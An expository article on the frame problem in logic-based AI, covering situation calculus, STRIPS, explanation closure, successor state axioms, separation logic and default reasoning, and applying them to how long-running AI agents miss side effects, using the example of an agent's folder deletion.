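# The frame problem and the tracking of unintended side effects in long-running AI agents

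## The frame problem and the terms needed to discuss it

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence and philosophy, is the problem of how to represent the consequences of an action without listing everything the action leaves unchanged. Anyone who acts needs to know both what changed and what did not, and the unchanged facts nearly always far outnumber the changed ones. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They had tried to prove in formal logic that one person could telephone another, and found that the proof failed unless they added that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

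Logicians worked on the problem most intensely in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Philosophers took from it a broader question about how a thinking being decides which of its beliefs an action affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved their version, but philosophers still disagree about the broader question.

The frame problem also has a practical side for AI systems that act on real computers. A long-running agent is an AI system that takes many dependent actions over hours or days with little supervision. A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task, and it is negative if the people concerned would object to it. An agent that assumes everything outside its task stays the same will be right almost every time, which is partly why the exceptions are hard to catch.

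### Situations, fluents and results

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will reach its goal. Such a program can use even an obvious fact only if the sentences in its memory imply it. They divided the design of an intelligent machine into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the stored facts, and a heuristic part, which finds those solutions. The frame problem first appeared in their paper, which dealt only with the epistemological part.

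Their notation, the situation calculus, has three main parts. A situation, written s, is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program holds only some facts about it. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as whether it is raining in a given place. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, so raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. Finally, result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s.

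With these ingredients one can write down what an action does. McCarthy and Hayes's rule for opening a safe with a key, with its symbols spelled out, comes to this:

at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

If person p is at the safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with that key. Logicians now call a rule of this kind an effect axiom. Having the key and being at the safe both depend on s, but fitting does not, so under this rule a key that fits the safe will always fit it. Choosing the fluents, which are the values that can vary from one situation to another, therefore also determines what cannot change.

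Later work changed the notation slightly. In *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, Soutchanski (2025) writes do(a, s) for the situation after action a in situation s, and S0 for the initial situation. Soutchanski also defines a situation as the sequence of actions that led to it, whereas McCarthy and Hayes meant a state of the world. The definitions differ when two sequences of actions end in the same state, which Soutchanski would count as two situations and McCarthy and Hayes as one. For a computer agent, the sequence is roughly a log of every command, and the state is roughly a snapshot of the disk. Below, "situation" means a state.

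### The telephone example

In the example that exposed the problem, person p wants to talk to person q and plans to look up q's number in the telephone book, then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down the premises that seemed necessary. At the start, p has the book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home. Looking up a listed number gives p the right number. If q is at home and p has a telephone, dialing the right number puts the two in conversation.

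The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Dialing happens after the lookup, and the rule for dialing requires that p has a telephone and q is at home in that later situation. The premises state these facts only about the starting situation. A valid proof would have to hold in every world consistent with the premises, including one in which opening a telephone book makes telephones vanish.

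McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting the rule for looking up a number, so that it also states that q stays where q was and that p keeps what p had. They admitted that these extra hypotheses were "quite ad hoc". Separated from the rest of the rule, the part about the telephone looks like this:

has(p, x, s) → has(p, x, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))

This is a frame axiom, a statement that a given action does not change a given fluent. It establishes persistence, or inertia, which means that something true at one moment is still true later.

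A single frame axiom is easy to write, but a domain can need a great many. McCarthy and Hayes noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn such conditions. A modest domain with 20 actions and 500 fluents has 20 × 500 = 10,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes 3 fluents, 20 × 3 = 60 of those pairs need effect axioms. The other 9,940 need frame axioms, about 166 for every effect axiom. Adding one more action of the same kind requires 3 more effect axioms and 497 more frame axioms.

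Soutchanski counts separately the axiom that a true fluent stays true and the axiom that a false one stays false. This doubles the worst case to 2 · A · F axioms for A actions and F fluents, or 20,000 for the same domain. Whoever writes the axioms must also think of every one, since a single omission can block a proof, as it did in the telephone example.

These figures count kinds of fact, not individual objects. A single frame axiom can state that painting any object does not change its position. This shortens the list, but makes each axiom broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the companion axiom that moving an object does not change its color, which fails when someone moves the object into a pot of paint.

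McCarthy and Hayes suggested possible solutions but explored none of them far. One was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by the fluents it changes, presuming the rest unchanged. The problem seems to take its name from this idea. Another was to let a program conclude that what normally happens will happen unless it has evidence otherwise, an early form of default reasoning. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy still described the task in much the same terms, as avoiding the need to state all the fluents that an action does not change.

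### Writing non-changes down and computing them

A shorter list would not remove the whole difficulty. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem, the effort of specifying what actions do not change, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing it. In the paper's example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poison. Proving from the axioms that poisoned milk would have killed her requires showing that she was alive when she drank. The premises state only that she was alive before he poured the milk, so the proof must also establish that she was still alive afterward.

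Carrying an unchanged fact forward takes one extra inference here. In a longer story, the program must carry each fact that a proof needs through every intermediate situation, one step at a time. If it needs 50 facts at the end of 200 actions, and none of the actions affects them, it makes 50 × 200 = 10,000 inferences to establish that they haven't changed. A compact notation does not help if the program still has to expand it at each step. Even a program that skips unchanged facts quickly might also skip one that did change.

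Two related problems complicate both tasks. One is that actions have indirect effects, or ramifications, which follow from a direct effect through some other fact or law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person who walks into a room and also brings in the shirt they are wearing. The other is the qualification problem, which is that it is impossible to list everything that could stop an action from having its normal effect. For example, a potato in the tailpipe can keep a car from starting, a case that Ginsberg and Smith credit to McCarthy in *Reasoning About Action II*.

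### A folder with a link in it

The discussion from here on uses one example. A user tells an agent to delete a folder called "test", which contains a link to another folder, "data", elsewhere on the disk. A link is a small entry that points to another location, and many programs treat the contents of that location as if they were stored where the link is. Some deletion commands remove only the link, while others follow it and delete the contents of "data". The agent's command in this example follows links.

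The example is realistic, and which of the two outcomes occurs can depend on the version of the software. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2022-21658)* (2022) describes a flaw in the function that the programming language Rust provides for deleting a folder and its contents. An attacker with the right timing could make the function follow a link and delete files that the attacker had no permission to touch. Agents also delete the wrong things without any attacker. According to a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders by mistake.

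In the situation calculus, the effect that the user asked for is simple: "test" does not exist in the situation after delete(test). To conclude that a file f in "data" survives, a program needs a frame axiom, and the obvious candidate is this:

in(f, data, s) → in(f, data, result(Agent, delete(test), s))

It looks as harmless as the axiom about the telephone, and on most disks it would be true. On this disk it is false. The loss of the files is an indirect effect, which comes about because of the link, and a rule for it would look like this:

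links(x, y, s) ∧ in(f, y, s) → ¬in(f, y, result(p, delete(x), s))

If folder x contains a link to folder y, then deleting x removes the files in y. Given this axiom, the frame axiom, and the fact that "test" links to "data", a program can prove that after "test" is deleted, the file is still in "data" and also that it is not. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the frame axiom needs an exception for links. Omitting the frame axiom is no better, because the program then cannot prove that any file in "data" survives any deletion, even one that has nothing to do with "data".

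The qualification problem also arises. The deletion may fail because another program has a file open, the agent lacks permission, or the disk has just gone offline.

An agent can go wrong here in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The agent can fail to predict the change, running the command without concluding that this will empty "data". It may not know about the link, or it may know about the link but not how this command treats links. It may also know both facts but never put them together. In McCarthy and Hayes's division, the agent lacks a fact in the first two cases and misses an inference in the third. Better axioms would help with a missing rule, but not with an inference that the agent never makes.

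The agent can fail to observe the change. The command finishes without an error message, and the agent lists the parent folder, sees that "test" is gone, and reports success. Unlike the program of 1969, which had to deduce everything about the new situation, the agent could list the contents of "data" in a fraction of a second, but it needs some reason to look there. Looking everywhere after every command is slow, and some effects, such as a sent email, may leave nothing on the disk to find.

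It can also fail to know that the change is unwanted. An agent might correctly predict the loss, check afterward that "data" is empty, and carry on because it takes the folder for scratch space. The agent is right if "data" held temporary files that some program will rebuild overnight, but if the folder held a year of measurements, the same command has caused a serious loss. Every fluent that the agent tracks can have the same value in both cases. The function result(p, σ, s) gives the situation that follows an action, but that situation includes the objections of the people affected only if someone has represented them in it.

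These failures can occur independently. An agent that predicted nothing may still notice the empty folder and restore it from a backup, while one with a perfect model of the file system may empty "data" deliberately. Evidence that a system predicts effects well therefore does not show that it would look for the ones it missed, and neither skill shows that it knows which effects matter to the user. Classical work on the frame problem mainly concerns prediction.

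### Why errors carry over in long runs

In late 2026, a typical long-running agent is a language model connected to a command line, a web browser or other software. People give it jobs such as rewriting a program, fixing failing tests or moving records between databases. The agent chooses a command, reads the output, and chooses the next command based on what it has read so far, often hundreds of times. It infers the computer's state partly from the outputs it has seen and partly by assuming that what it saw earlier hasn't changed.

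That assumption is persistence again, and it preserves false beliefs as well as true ones. Suppose the agent deletes "test" at step 40 and still believes that "data" is full. At step 60 a program crashes because it cannot find its input. The agent, sure that the input is there, looks for a fault in the program and rewrites code that was working. At step 90 it runs the nightly backup, which copies the empty folder over the last good copy of the files. Each of these later steps is reasonable given what the agent believes. The agent could have restored the files at any point before step 90, but the visible symptom was a crash in a different program, which drew attention away from the deletion.

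Longer runs make this worse, even for a careful agent. Suppose each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unnoticed error about the state, independent of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If an error occurs, more than half of the run remains, on average, after the first one. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong belief tends to produce others, so the calculation leaves out the damage done after the first mistake.

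*The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970), published a year after the problem got its name, describes it as the difficulty of creating and maintaining an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of a problem-solving process. Raphael offered no solution, but this wording fits a long-running agent better than the count of axioms does. Nobody writes 9,940 frame axioms for a language model, but the agent still has to keep its picture of the disk accurate from one command to the next, including the parts it has no plan to touch.

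## Methods that list only what an action changes, from 1971

A simple program has no need of frame axioms. After the statement x := 5, the variable x holds 5 and every other variable holds what it held before, and the programmer never writes the second part down. McCarthy and Hayes suggested treating actions in the same way. In the notation of the programming language ALGOL, a person p's walk to place y would be a single assignment:

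location(p) := y

Assignment leaves everything else unchanged. Since p might be unable to reach y, they replaced the right-hand side with tryfor(y, x), which equals y if the walk succeeds and x, the starting place, if something blocks it. They also noticed a harder problem, that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. They thought ALGOL's block structure might help with this, but did not pursue it.

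In the running example, the assignment would be exists(test) := false. It is correct about "test", but it also implies that every file in "data" remains in place. That is true only if no link leads from one folder to the other, a condition the assignment cannot express.

### STRIPS

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned a robot's movements by listing only the relations that each action changes and treating all the others as still true. In *STRIPS*, a technical note from before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that they chose this method to avoid a difficulty with an earlier problem solver by Green. Green's program treated planning as one long proof and needed a special axiom for each relation that an action left alone. After every move of the robot, it might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been.

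An operator is the description of one kind of action. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, the journal paper on the working program, give this one for pushing object k from place m to place n:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

STRIPS keeps a model of the world as a set of logical formulas. To apply an operator, it proves the precondition from the current model, removes the formulas on the operator's delete list, inserts those on its add list, and keeps the rest. STRIPS uses its theorem prover only to check things about one model at a time, such as whether an action is possible or the goal is satisfied, and not to update the model.

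In one worked example, the robot has to gather three boxes at places b, c and d. STRIPS finds a plan with four steps: go to c, push the second box to b, go to d, push the third box to b. The first box stays at b, and no operator in the plan mentions it, so its position needs no proof. Green's program could not solve this version, although it had solved one that needed only two actions.

Copying hundreds of formulas for every model would have taken too much storage, so Fikes and Nilsson stored each formula once, with a flag for whether it was visible. They recorded each new model as two short lists, one of formulas deleted from the initial model and one of formulas added to it. Together the lists resemble a state diff, which is made by examining a system twice and listing every difference between the two recorded states. STRIPS, however, calculates its lists from the operator descriptions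 alone.

The difference matters when the agent deletes "test". A reasonable operator for delete(x) has exists(x) as its precondition and ¬exists(x) on its add list. Its delete list contains exists(x), links(x, $) and in($, x), where the dollar sign, a convention of Fikes and Nilsson's, matches anything. The initial model contains four facts, and f is a file in "data":

| Fact | Before | In the model after delete(test) | On the disk |
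|---|---|---|---|
| exists(test) | true | false | false |
| links(test, data) | true | removed | false |
| exists(data) | true | true | true |
| in(f, data) | true | true | false |

The last row is wrong about the one file that matters, but the STRIPS model is consistent, so nothing in it reveals the mistake. The frame axiom for this case did expose the mistake, because it contradicted the rule about links.

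One could write a second operator for folders with links, delete(x, y), with links(x, y) in its precondition and in($, y) on its delete list. That works only for a folder with exactly one link. A folder with two links needs another operator, and so does a link to a folder that itself contains a link, because an operator's lists have a fixed form while the arrangement of links on a disk can vary. The first operator also needs a new precondition, that x contains no links, which the agent can prove only if it has checked x for links.

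The delete list leaves room for caution. Fikes and Nilsson put on it whatever "might no longer be true", so removing a fact from the model leaves open whether it is still true. They accepted that their rules would sometimes remove facts needlessly. An operator for deletion could therefore drop every fact about the contents of every folder. The model would then contain nothing false about "data", and the agent would have a reason to check that folder, but it would have to check every other folder too.

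STRIPS also handled one kind of knock-on change. The program could derive from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, and it stored those positions with the conclusion. Before using the conclusion again, it checked that both positions were still in the model. Suppose an agent had derived from in(f, data) that an analysis program could run. If the delete list had covered f, the agent would also have stopped treating the program as able to run, and the crash at step 60 would have been easy to explain. The mechanism traces consequences well, provided that someone has listed the first change.

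### The sleeping dog strategy

In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) calls STRIPS's method the "sleeping dog" strategy. STRIPS updates the facts on an operator's lists and leaves all others unchanged.

With frame axioms, carrying 50 unchanged facts through 200 actions took 10,000 inferences. If each action changes 3 facts, the sleeping dog strategy takes 650 operations, made up of 600 updates (200 × 3) and one lookup for each of the 50 facts. Schubert describes a table that makes the lookups fast. It files each fact under a key that leaves out the situation, with the newest entry first, so finding the latest value takes about the same time however long the plan is.

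But if nobody registers a change, the old value stays at the front of the table, and the program returns it as current. In a long run, the entry for in(f, data) dates from before step 40 and looks the same as the entries that are still correct.

### Explanation closure

A different question leads to a safer rule. Frame axioms start from an action and list what it leaves alone. In 1987, Andrew Haas proposed starting from a change and listing the actions that could have produced it. Schubert, who extended the idea, calls such statements explanation closure axioms. If a robot R stops holding an object x, for example, then it put x down or dropped it:

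holding(R, x, s) ∧ ¬holding(R, x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(R, x) ∨ a = drop(R, x)

Here do(a, s) is again the situation after action a in situation s. By the axiom, a robot holding an object stops holding it only if it puts the object down or drops it. Walking across the room is neither of these actions, so the robot still holds the object afterward. This inference also assumes that actions with different names are different actions. The single axiom replaces separate frame axioms for walking, painting, dyeing and every other action that does not affect the robot's grip.

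Explanation closure also works with partial knowledge. In Schubert's example, a robot drops a cup that may or may not be fragile. The effect axiom states only that a fragile object breaks when dropped. The closure axiom states that if an object breaks, it was dropped. It doesn't follow from these axioms that the cup broke or that it survived, and Schubert thinks this is correct. With methods that minimize change, it would follow that the cup did not break and was therefore not fragile.

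For the file f in "data", the closure axiom might be:

in(f, data, s) ∧ ¬in(f, data, do(a, s)) → a = delete(f) ∨ a = delete(data) ∨ ∃x (a = delete(x) ∧ links(x, data, s))

If f is gone, then someone deleted f, or deleted "data", or deleted a folder with a link to "data". An agent can use this axiom forward, to conclude that editing a document or running a test leaves f where it is. It can also reason backward from a missing file to the cause. When the analysis program crashes at step 60 and the agent finds f missing, by the axiom, only three kinds of command could have removed it. The agent can search its own log for them, and the only match is the deletion at step 40, provided it also recorded that "test" contained a link. If the log contains no match, then either the axiom omits a cause or someone else removed f.

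Schubert also used these axioms to keep the sleeping dog strategy from relying on outdated facts. Each axiom lists the actions that could explain a change in a particular fact. When the agent takes one of those actions, the program briefly tries to prove that the fact changed and, at the same time, that it did not. If both attempts fail, the program marks the fact as questionable and stops relying on its old value. In Schubert's example, a robot goes to stand next to one of two neighboring windows. It was not next to the other window before, but it may be now, so the program marks that fact as questionable. The robot was not next to the door either, and this fact keeps its old value because the door is far from the window.

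Critics of explanation closure often complain that its axioms must be revised when the modeled world gets richer. For example, an axiom that lists only painting and papering as ways to change a wall's color fails once someone can also spray, tile or panel the wall. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, replies that effect axioms have the same weakness, since paint can dry out and brushes can be the wrong size, yet few researchers hesitate to use them. This is a fair point about the work of writing axioms, but errors in effect axioms are easier to notice. An agent that wrongly expects its painting to succeed will probably look at the wall, while an agent whose closure axioms omit a cause can wrongly expect some other fact to stay the same and may never check it.

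### Reiter's successor state axiom

In 1991, Raymond Reiter combined effect axioms and explanation closure axioms into a single formula for each fluent. He was responding in part to the Yale shooting problem, a puzzle in which default rules for persistence allowed an unwanted conclusion. The derivation below follows Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*.

Take any fluent F. First collect every effect axiom that makes F true, and write P(a, s) for the condition that action a, taken in situation s, is one of those cases. Then collect every effect axiom that makes F false, and write N(a, s) for the corresponding condition:

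P(a, s) → F(do(a, s))

N(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

For the fluent "x is broken", P holds if a is the dropping of x and x is fragile, or if a is the explosion of a bomb next to x. N holds if a is the repair of x.

So far nothing follows about the actions that appear in neither condition. The next step is to assume that the two conditions are complete, so that F never changes in any other way:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → P(a, s)

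F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → N(a, s)

These are explanation closure axioms. Assume also that P and N never hold together, since no action can make F both true and false. Now suppose that F is false in s. Then it is true after a exactly when P holds. Suppose instead that F is true in s. Then it is false after a exactly when N holds. One formula covers both cases:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

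Under the successor state axiom, F holds after an action if and only if the action made F true, or F was already true and the action did not make it false.

For the fluent "data exists", in a system where folders come and go only by commands to create or delete them, the axiom is short:

exists(data, do(a, s)) ↔ a = create(data) ∨ (exists(data, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(data))

Given that "data" exists at the start, it follows that "data" exists after delete(test), and this is true. The folder is still there, with nothing in it. An agent that tracks only this fluent will be right at every step and will never learn that the files have gone. It needs an axiom for the contents as well:

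in(f, data, do(a, s)) ↔ a = save(f, data) ∨ (in(f, data, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(f) ∧ a ≠ delete(data) ∧ ¬∃x (a = delete(x) ∧ links(x, data, s)))

The axiom implies that f is gone after delete(test) if it includes the final clause, and that f is still there if it doesn't. The completeness assumption turns the missing clause into a false conclusion. Effect axioms alone would not have settled whether f still exists, but once the author declares that the listed causes are all the causes, the axiom implies that nothing else can remove f. Even the short axiom for "data exists" fails on a disk where someone can delete or rename a folder that contains "data".

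For the domain of 20 actions and 500 fluents, Reiter's method replaces the 60 effect axioms and 9,940 frame axioms with 500 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and adds 20 axioms that give the preconditions of the actions. It also needs 190 axioms stating that differently named actions differ, one for each pair of actions, but a program can generate those. Brachman and Levesque point out that the successor state axioms do not become unreasonably long, because the length of each one depends on how many actions affect its fluent. With 60 effects spread over 500 fluents, at least 440 of the axioms only state that the fluent never changes. Adding an action that changes 3 fluents means editing 3 successor state axioms instead of writing 497 new frame axioms.

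Reiter's axiom reduces the amount of writing more than the amount of calculation. To find out whether f is in "data" after 200 commands, a program that works back through the axiom still applies it 200 times. Schubert's guarded table addresses this repeated calculation.

Schubert also doubted that effects and explanations always match exactly. A command that sends a robot to an object x puts it next to x, but the robot may also end up next to other things near x, depending on its path. "The robot is next to x if and only if it went to x" is therefore false. It is still true that the robot comes to be next to x only if it went to x or to something near x. This rules out most changes without predicting exactly which ones occur, so Schubert kept the two kinds of axiom separate. The same approach suits a deletion command whose treatment of links varies between versions, because the agent can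 know that f might disappear without being able to predict that it will.

### "Modifies" clauses and the frame rule

People who prove computer programs correct met the same problem. They describe a procedure by a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterward. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter found that such descriptions become long and hard to change because they offer no way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else". They connected this to the frame problem in artificial intelligence.

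A common remedy is a "modifies" clause, which lists the variables that a procedure is allowed to change. A verifier checks the procedure's code against the list, so anyone who calls the procedure can rely on everything else staying the same. This clearly improves on STRIPS, where nothing checks the author's lists, but it is laborious. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, still counted framing among the most vexing open problems in verifying object-oriented programs. Meyer's own method infers the list of permitted changes from the postconditions and separately calculates what the code actually changes.

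The trouble comes from shared references, where two names lead to the same thing. Suppose the variables x and y each hold the address of a memory cell containing 7, and a command stores 0 in the cell at x. If x and y hold the same address, the cell at y now contains 0 too. A clause that lists only variables does not show this change, because the command assigns nothing to y itself. Similarly, the link in "test" gives the file f a second name, so a command that seems to concern one folder changes another.

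Separation logic deals with this by making separateness part of the description. O'Hearn, John Reynolds, Hongseok Yang and Samin Ishtiaq first developed it around the turn of the millennium (O'Hearn, 2012, *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)*). It adds a new way to join two statements. P ∗ Q means that the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and Q of the other. "The cell at x contains 7 ∗ the cell at y contains 7" can therefore be true only if x and y are different addresses. Reynolds notes in *Separation Logic* that this expresses constraints on shared references concisely. Stating in ordinary logic that 100 addresses are all different takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 inequalities, while joining 100 descriptions of cells takes 99 stars.

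The frame rule builds on this. Write {P} C {Q} for the claim that if P holds before command C runs, then Q holds when it finishes. The rule is:

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Here R is any statement about the rest of memory that mentions no variable to which C assigns. The rule is sound because P must describe every existing cell that C accesses; otherwise the proof of {P} C {Q} would fail. So a proof about a few cells extends to a memory of any size, and whatever was true of the other cells is still true after C runs. O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang present this explicitly as a rule for introducing frame axioms. Nobody has to write the axioms down, because the rule produces whichever one a proof needs. *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning* (Yang and O'Hearn, 2002) proves the rule sound and, in a sense, complete.

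Applied by analogy to the disk, the rule handles the link correctly. The command delete(test) follows links, so a correct description of what it touches includes the files in "data". Those files cannot then belong to the separate remainder R, so the proof that f survives fails. Failing to prove that f is safe is better than wrongly concluding that it is, as STRIPS did. But this result depends on a correct description of the command. A verifier can establish one from the command's source code, but for a remote service whose code the agent cannot read, someone has to write the description without being able to check it against the code.

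Sharing is still awkward. If two folders both link to "data", the star cannot put "data" in both parts of the disk. Both folders and "data" must be described as a single piece, and the frame rule protects only what lies outside it. The more links a disk has, the less the rule protects. Chu and Jaffar, in *Local Reasoning on Recursive Data Structures*, observe that separation logic does not easily accommodate shared or cyclic structures, and O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) describe pointers as a particularly stubborn obstacle to reasoning about one module at a time. Later versions of the logic replace simple access with ownership and permissions, so that several parts of a program can read the same cell as long as none of them writes to it. *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part II* (2013) instead explicitly names the region of memory that each command may touch, which keeps the statements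 in ordinary logic and makes them easier to check automatically.

### A complete list and a single actor

None of these methods reveals an effect that its author did not know about or could not derive from the code. They also assume that nothing else changes the world during an action. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1996), in *Explaining Explanation Closure*, restrict the claim for explanation closure to "serial worlds with fully specified actions", in which one action happens at a time and its description is complete. Brachman and Levesque list similar limits for Reiter's solution, which requires every action to have a definite outcome and allows no hidden actions from outside.

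The second limit is an assumption implicit in the notation, that nobody else acts. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from action a, which leaves no room for anything that someone else did in the meantime. In a 1994 paper, Schubert states this assumption explicitly and calls it "action closure", the claim that one knows all the relevant actions. He defends it as practically certain. Someone who plans to paint a wall can arrange to be alone in the room, or to have only helpers who will not interfere. If a prankster hiding in the closet repaints the wall red, the painter can revise the record of what happened. A software agent can sometimes prevent interference by working on a private copy of the disk or by locking a folder. But it cannot lock a shared calendar for two days, and its user may well save new files in "data" while it works.

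Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, worked out how unseen actions by others affect an agent's knowledge. Their example is a set of software agents that schedule meetings. If each agent allows for any number of unseen actions at every step, it loses whatever it knew about facts that others can change. They expected this to leave agents knowing too little in most settings. The approach worked for meetings because only one agent could change each user's schedule, so every agent still knew the schedule it managed. For other settings, they suggested assuming that all actions are public, or that nobody else has acted, and having the agent revise its beliefs when it discovers an inconsistency. They had not yet formalized the revision. A successor state axiom can't do it, because once the axiom has been used to prove that f is in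 "data", seeing an empty folder only produces a contradiction.

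## Persistence as a default and the Yale shooting problem, 1977 to 1987

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. People, by contrast, assume that the milk they bought yesterday is still in the fridge, and drop the assumption when someone mentions having finished it. From the late 1970s, logicians tried to make facts persist by default in this way. The Yale shooting problem, a three-step story about a gun, then showed that their logics did not give the intended conclusions.

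The obvious way to write "facts persist unless something changes them" in classical logic is to list the exceptions, as explanation closure does. Nobody can finish such a list, and even with a complete one, the agent would have to prove that every exception is absent before concluding that a fact persists. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter gives the example of an axiom stating that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. If all one knows about Tweety is that she is a bird, one cannot prove that she flies, because one cannot prove that she is not a penguin.

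### "Normally", "consistent" and "probably"

McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a way out in the paper that named the frame problem. They listed seven things that could spoil the telephone call. The page with q's number might be torn out, for example, p might be blind, or someone might have inked out the number. This is the qualification problem, and to get around it they added three operators to the logic: normally(Φ), consistent(Φ) and probably(Φ), where Φ is any sentence. The main rule, in which ⊢ means "one may infer", is:

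normally(Φ), consistent(Φ) ⊢ probably(Φ)

If something is normally true and does not contradict anything stated so far, then it is probably true. For example, if dialing the number of someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation, then a caller will probably get through. If someone adds that the telephone system is out of order, and that nobody gets through when it is, that conclusion no longer follows, but the rule for dialing does not have to change. McCarthy and Hayes thought that many of the facts that had required frame axioms might be handled the same way.

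They attached no numbers to "probably", because the information needed to assign them is not usually available. They also warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". They already saw a weakness in the rule for adding consistent(Φ), which was not computable because no program can decide in general whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others.

### Reiter's default rules

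In 1972 Erik Sandewall proposed replacing all the frame axioms with one rule of inference. In Reiter's paraphrase, the rule is that every action leaves every relation unaffected unless one can deduce otherwise. To show that a cube is still in place after someone paints a box blue, a program tries to prove that the cube is *not* there. If it can't, it concludes that the cube is there.

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed a general logic for such rules. A default rule has the form α : M β / γ. It means that if one believes α, and β is consistent with what one believes, then one should believe γ. Write holds(f, s) for "fluent f is true in situation s", so that a single rule can cover every fluent. A default rule for persistence is then:

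holds(f, s) : M holds(f, do(a, s)) / holds(f, do(a, s))

This rule handles the folder better than the frame axiom did. If the agent knows that "test" links to "data" and knows how its command treats links, the survival of f is inconsistent with its beliefs, so the rule does not apply and no contradiction arises. An agent that has not noticed the link will still wrongly conclude that f survives. But it can withdraw that conclusion when it finds the link, because Reiter regarded default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

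Withdrawing one belief may require withdrawing others. In an example from Reiter's earlier paper, a travel-planning program assumes by default that a traveler starts from Palo Alto and plans the trip from there. If the traveler turns out to start from Los Angeles, the program must redo the first leg and possibly the last. To find those parts, it must have stored the default assumptions that support each conclusion, much as STRIPS stored the box positions behind a derived conclusion.

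### McCarthy's circumscription

John McCarthy took another route, which kept the reasoning inside ordinary logic. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, began from the habit of jumping to the conclusion that the objects one can show to have a property are the only ones that have it. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to one all-purpose property, being abnormal, written ab. The rule for persistence becomes an axiom:

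holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

A fact persists through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. By itself the axiom achieves little, since no premise states that anything is *not* abnormal. Circumscription adds a formula that keeps the abnormal cases to a minimum. If A(ab) stands for all the axioms together, the simplest version of the formula is:

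A(ab) ∧ ∀ab′ [A(ab′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x (ab(x) ↔ ab′(x))]

Here ab′ is any candidate list of abnormal cases. If ab′ satisfies the axioms and every case in it is also in ab, then the two lists are the same, so removing cases from ab always violates an axiom. McCarthy also let other facts, such as which birds fly, vary as the list shrinks.

A model is one complete way the world could be, given the axioms. It is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in every minimal model.

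McCarthy used this to describe a world of blocks that a person can move and paint. A block keeps its color unless something is abnormal, and painting the block is abnormal with respect to its color. Location works the same way. Nobody then has to state that painting leaves a block where it is, and McCarthy wrote that these axioms solved the frame problem for this small world.

The same paper describes a problem with minimizing abnormality. Suppose that things normally do not fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary. Tweety must then be an exception to one of the two defaults, but minimizing abnormality does not determine which one, so it does not settle whether Tweety flies. McCarthy hoped to deal with such cases by ranking some kinds of abnormality above others, but had no general method for choosing the ranks.

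### Load, wait, shoot

Logicians had studied the formal properties of these systems, and other researchers had used default rules informally, but few had checked whether the logics gave the expected answers to practical problems. In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, did so with a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. Later writers call the victim Fred. In the notation used here, the axioms are:

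1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, do(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, do(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

Under the first three axioms, Fred is alive at the start, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting the loaded gun kills Fred and is abnormal with respect to his being alive. The last axiom is McCarthy's rule for persistence. No axiom is specific to waiting, because waiting stands for a period when nothing of interest happens.

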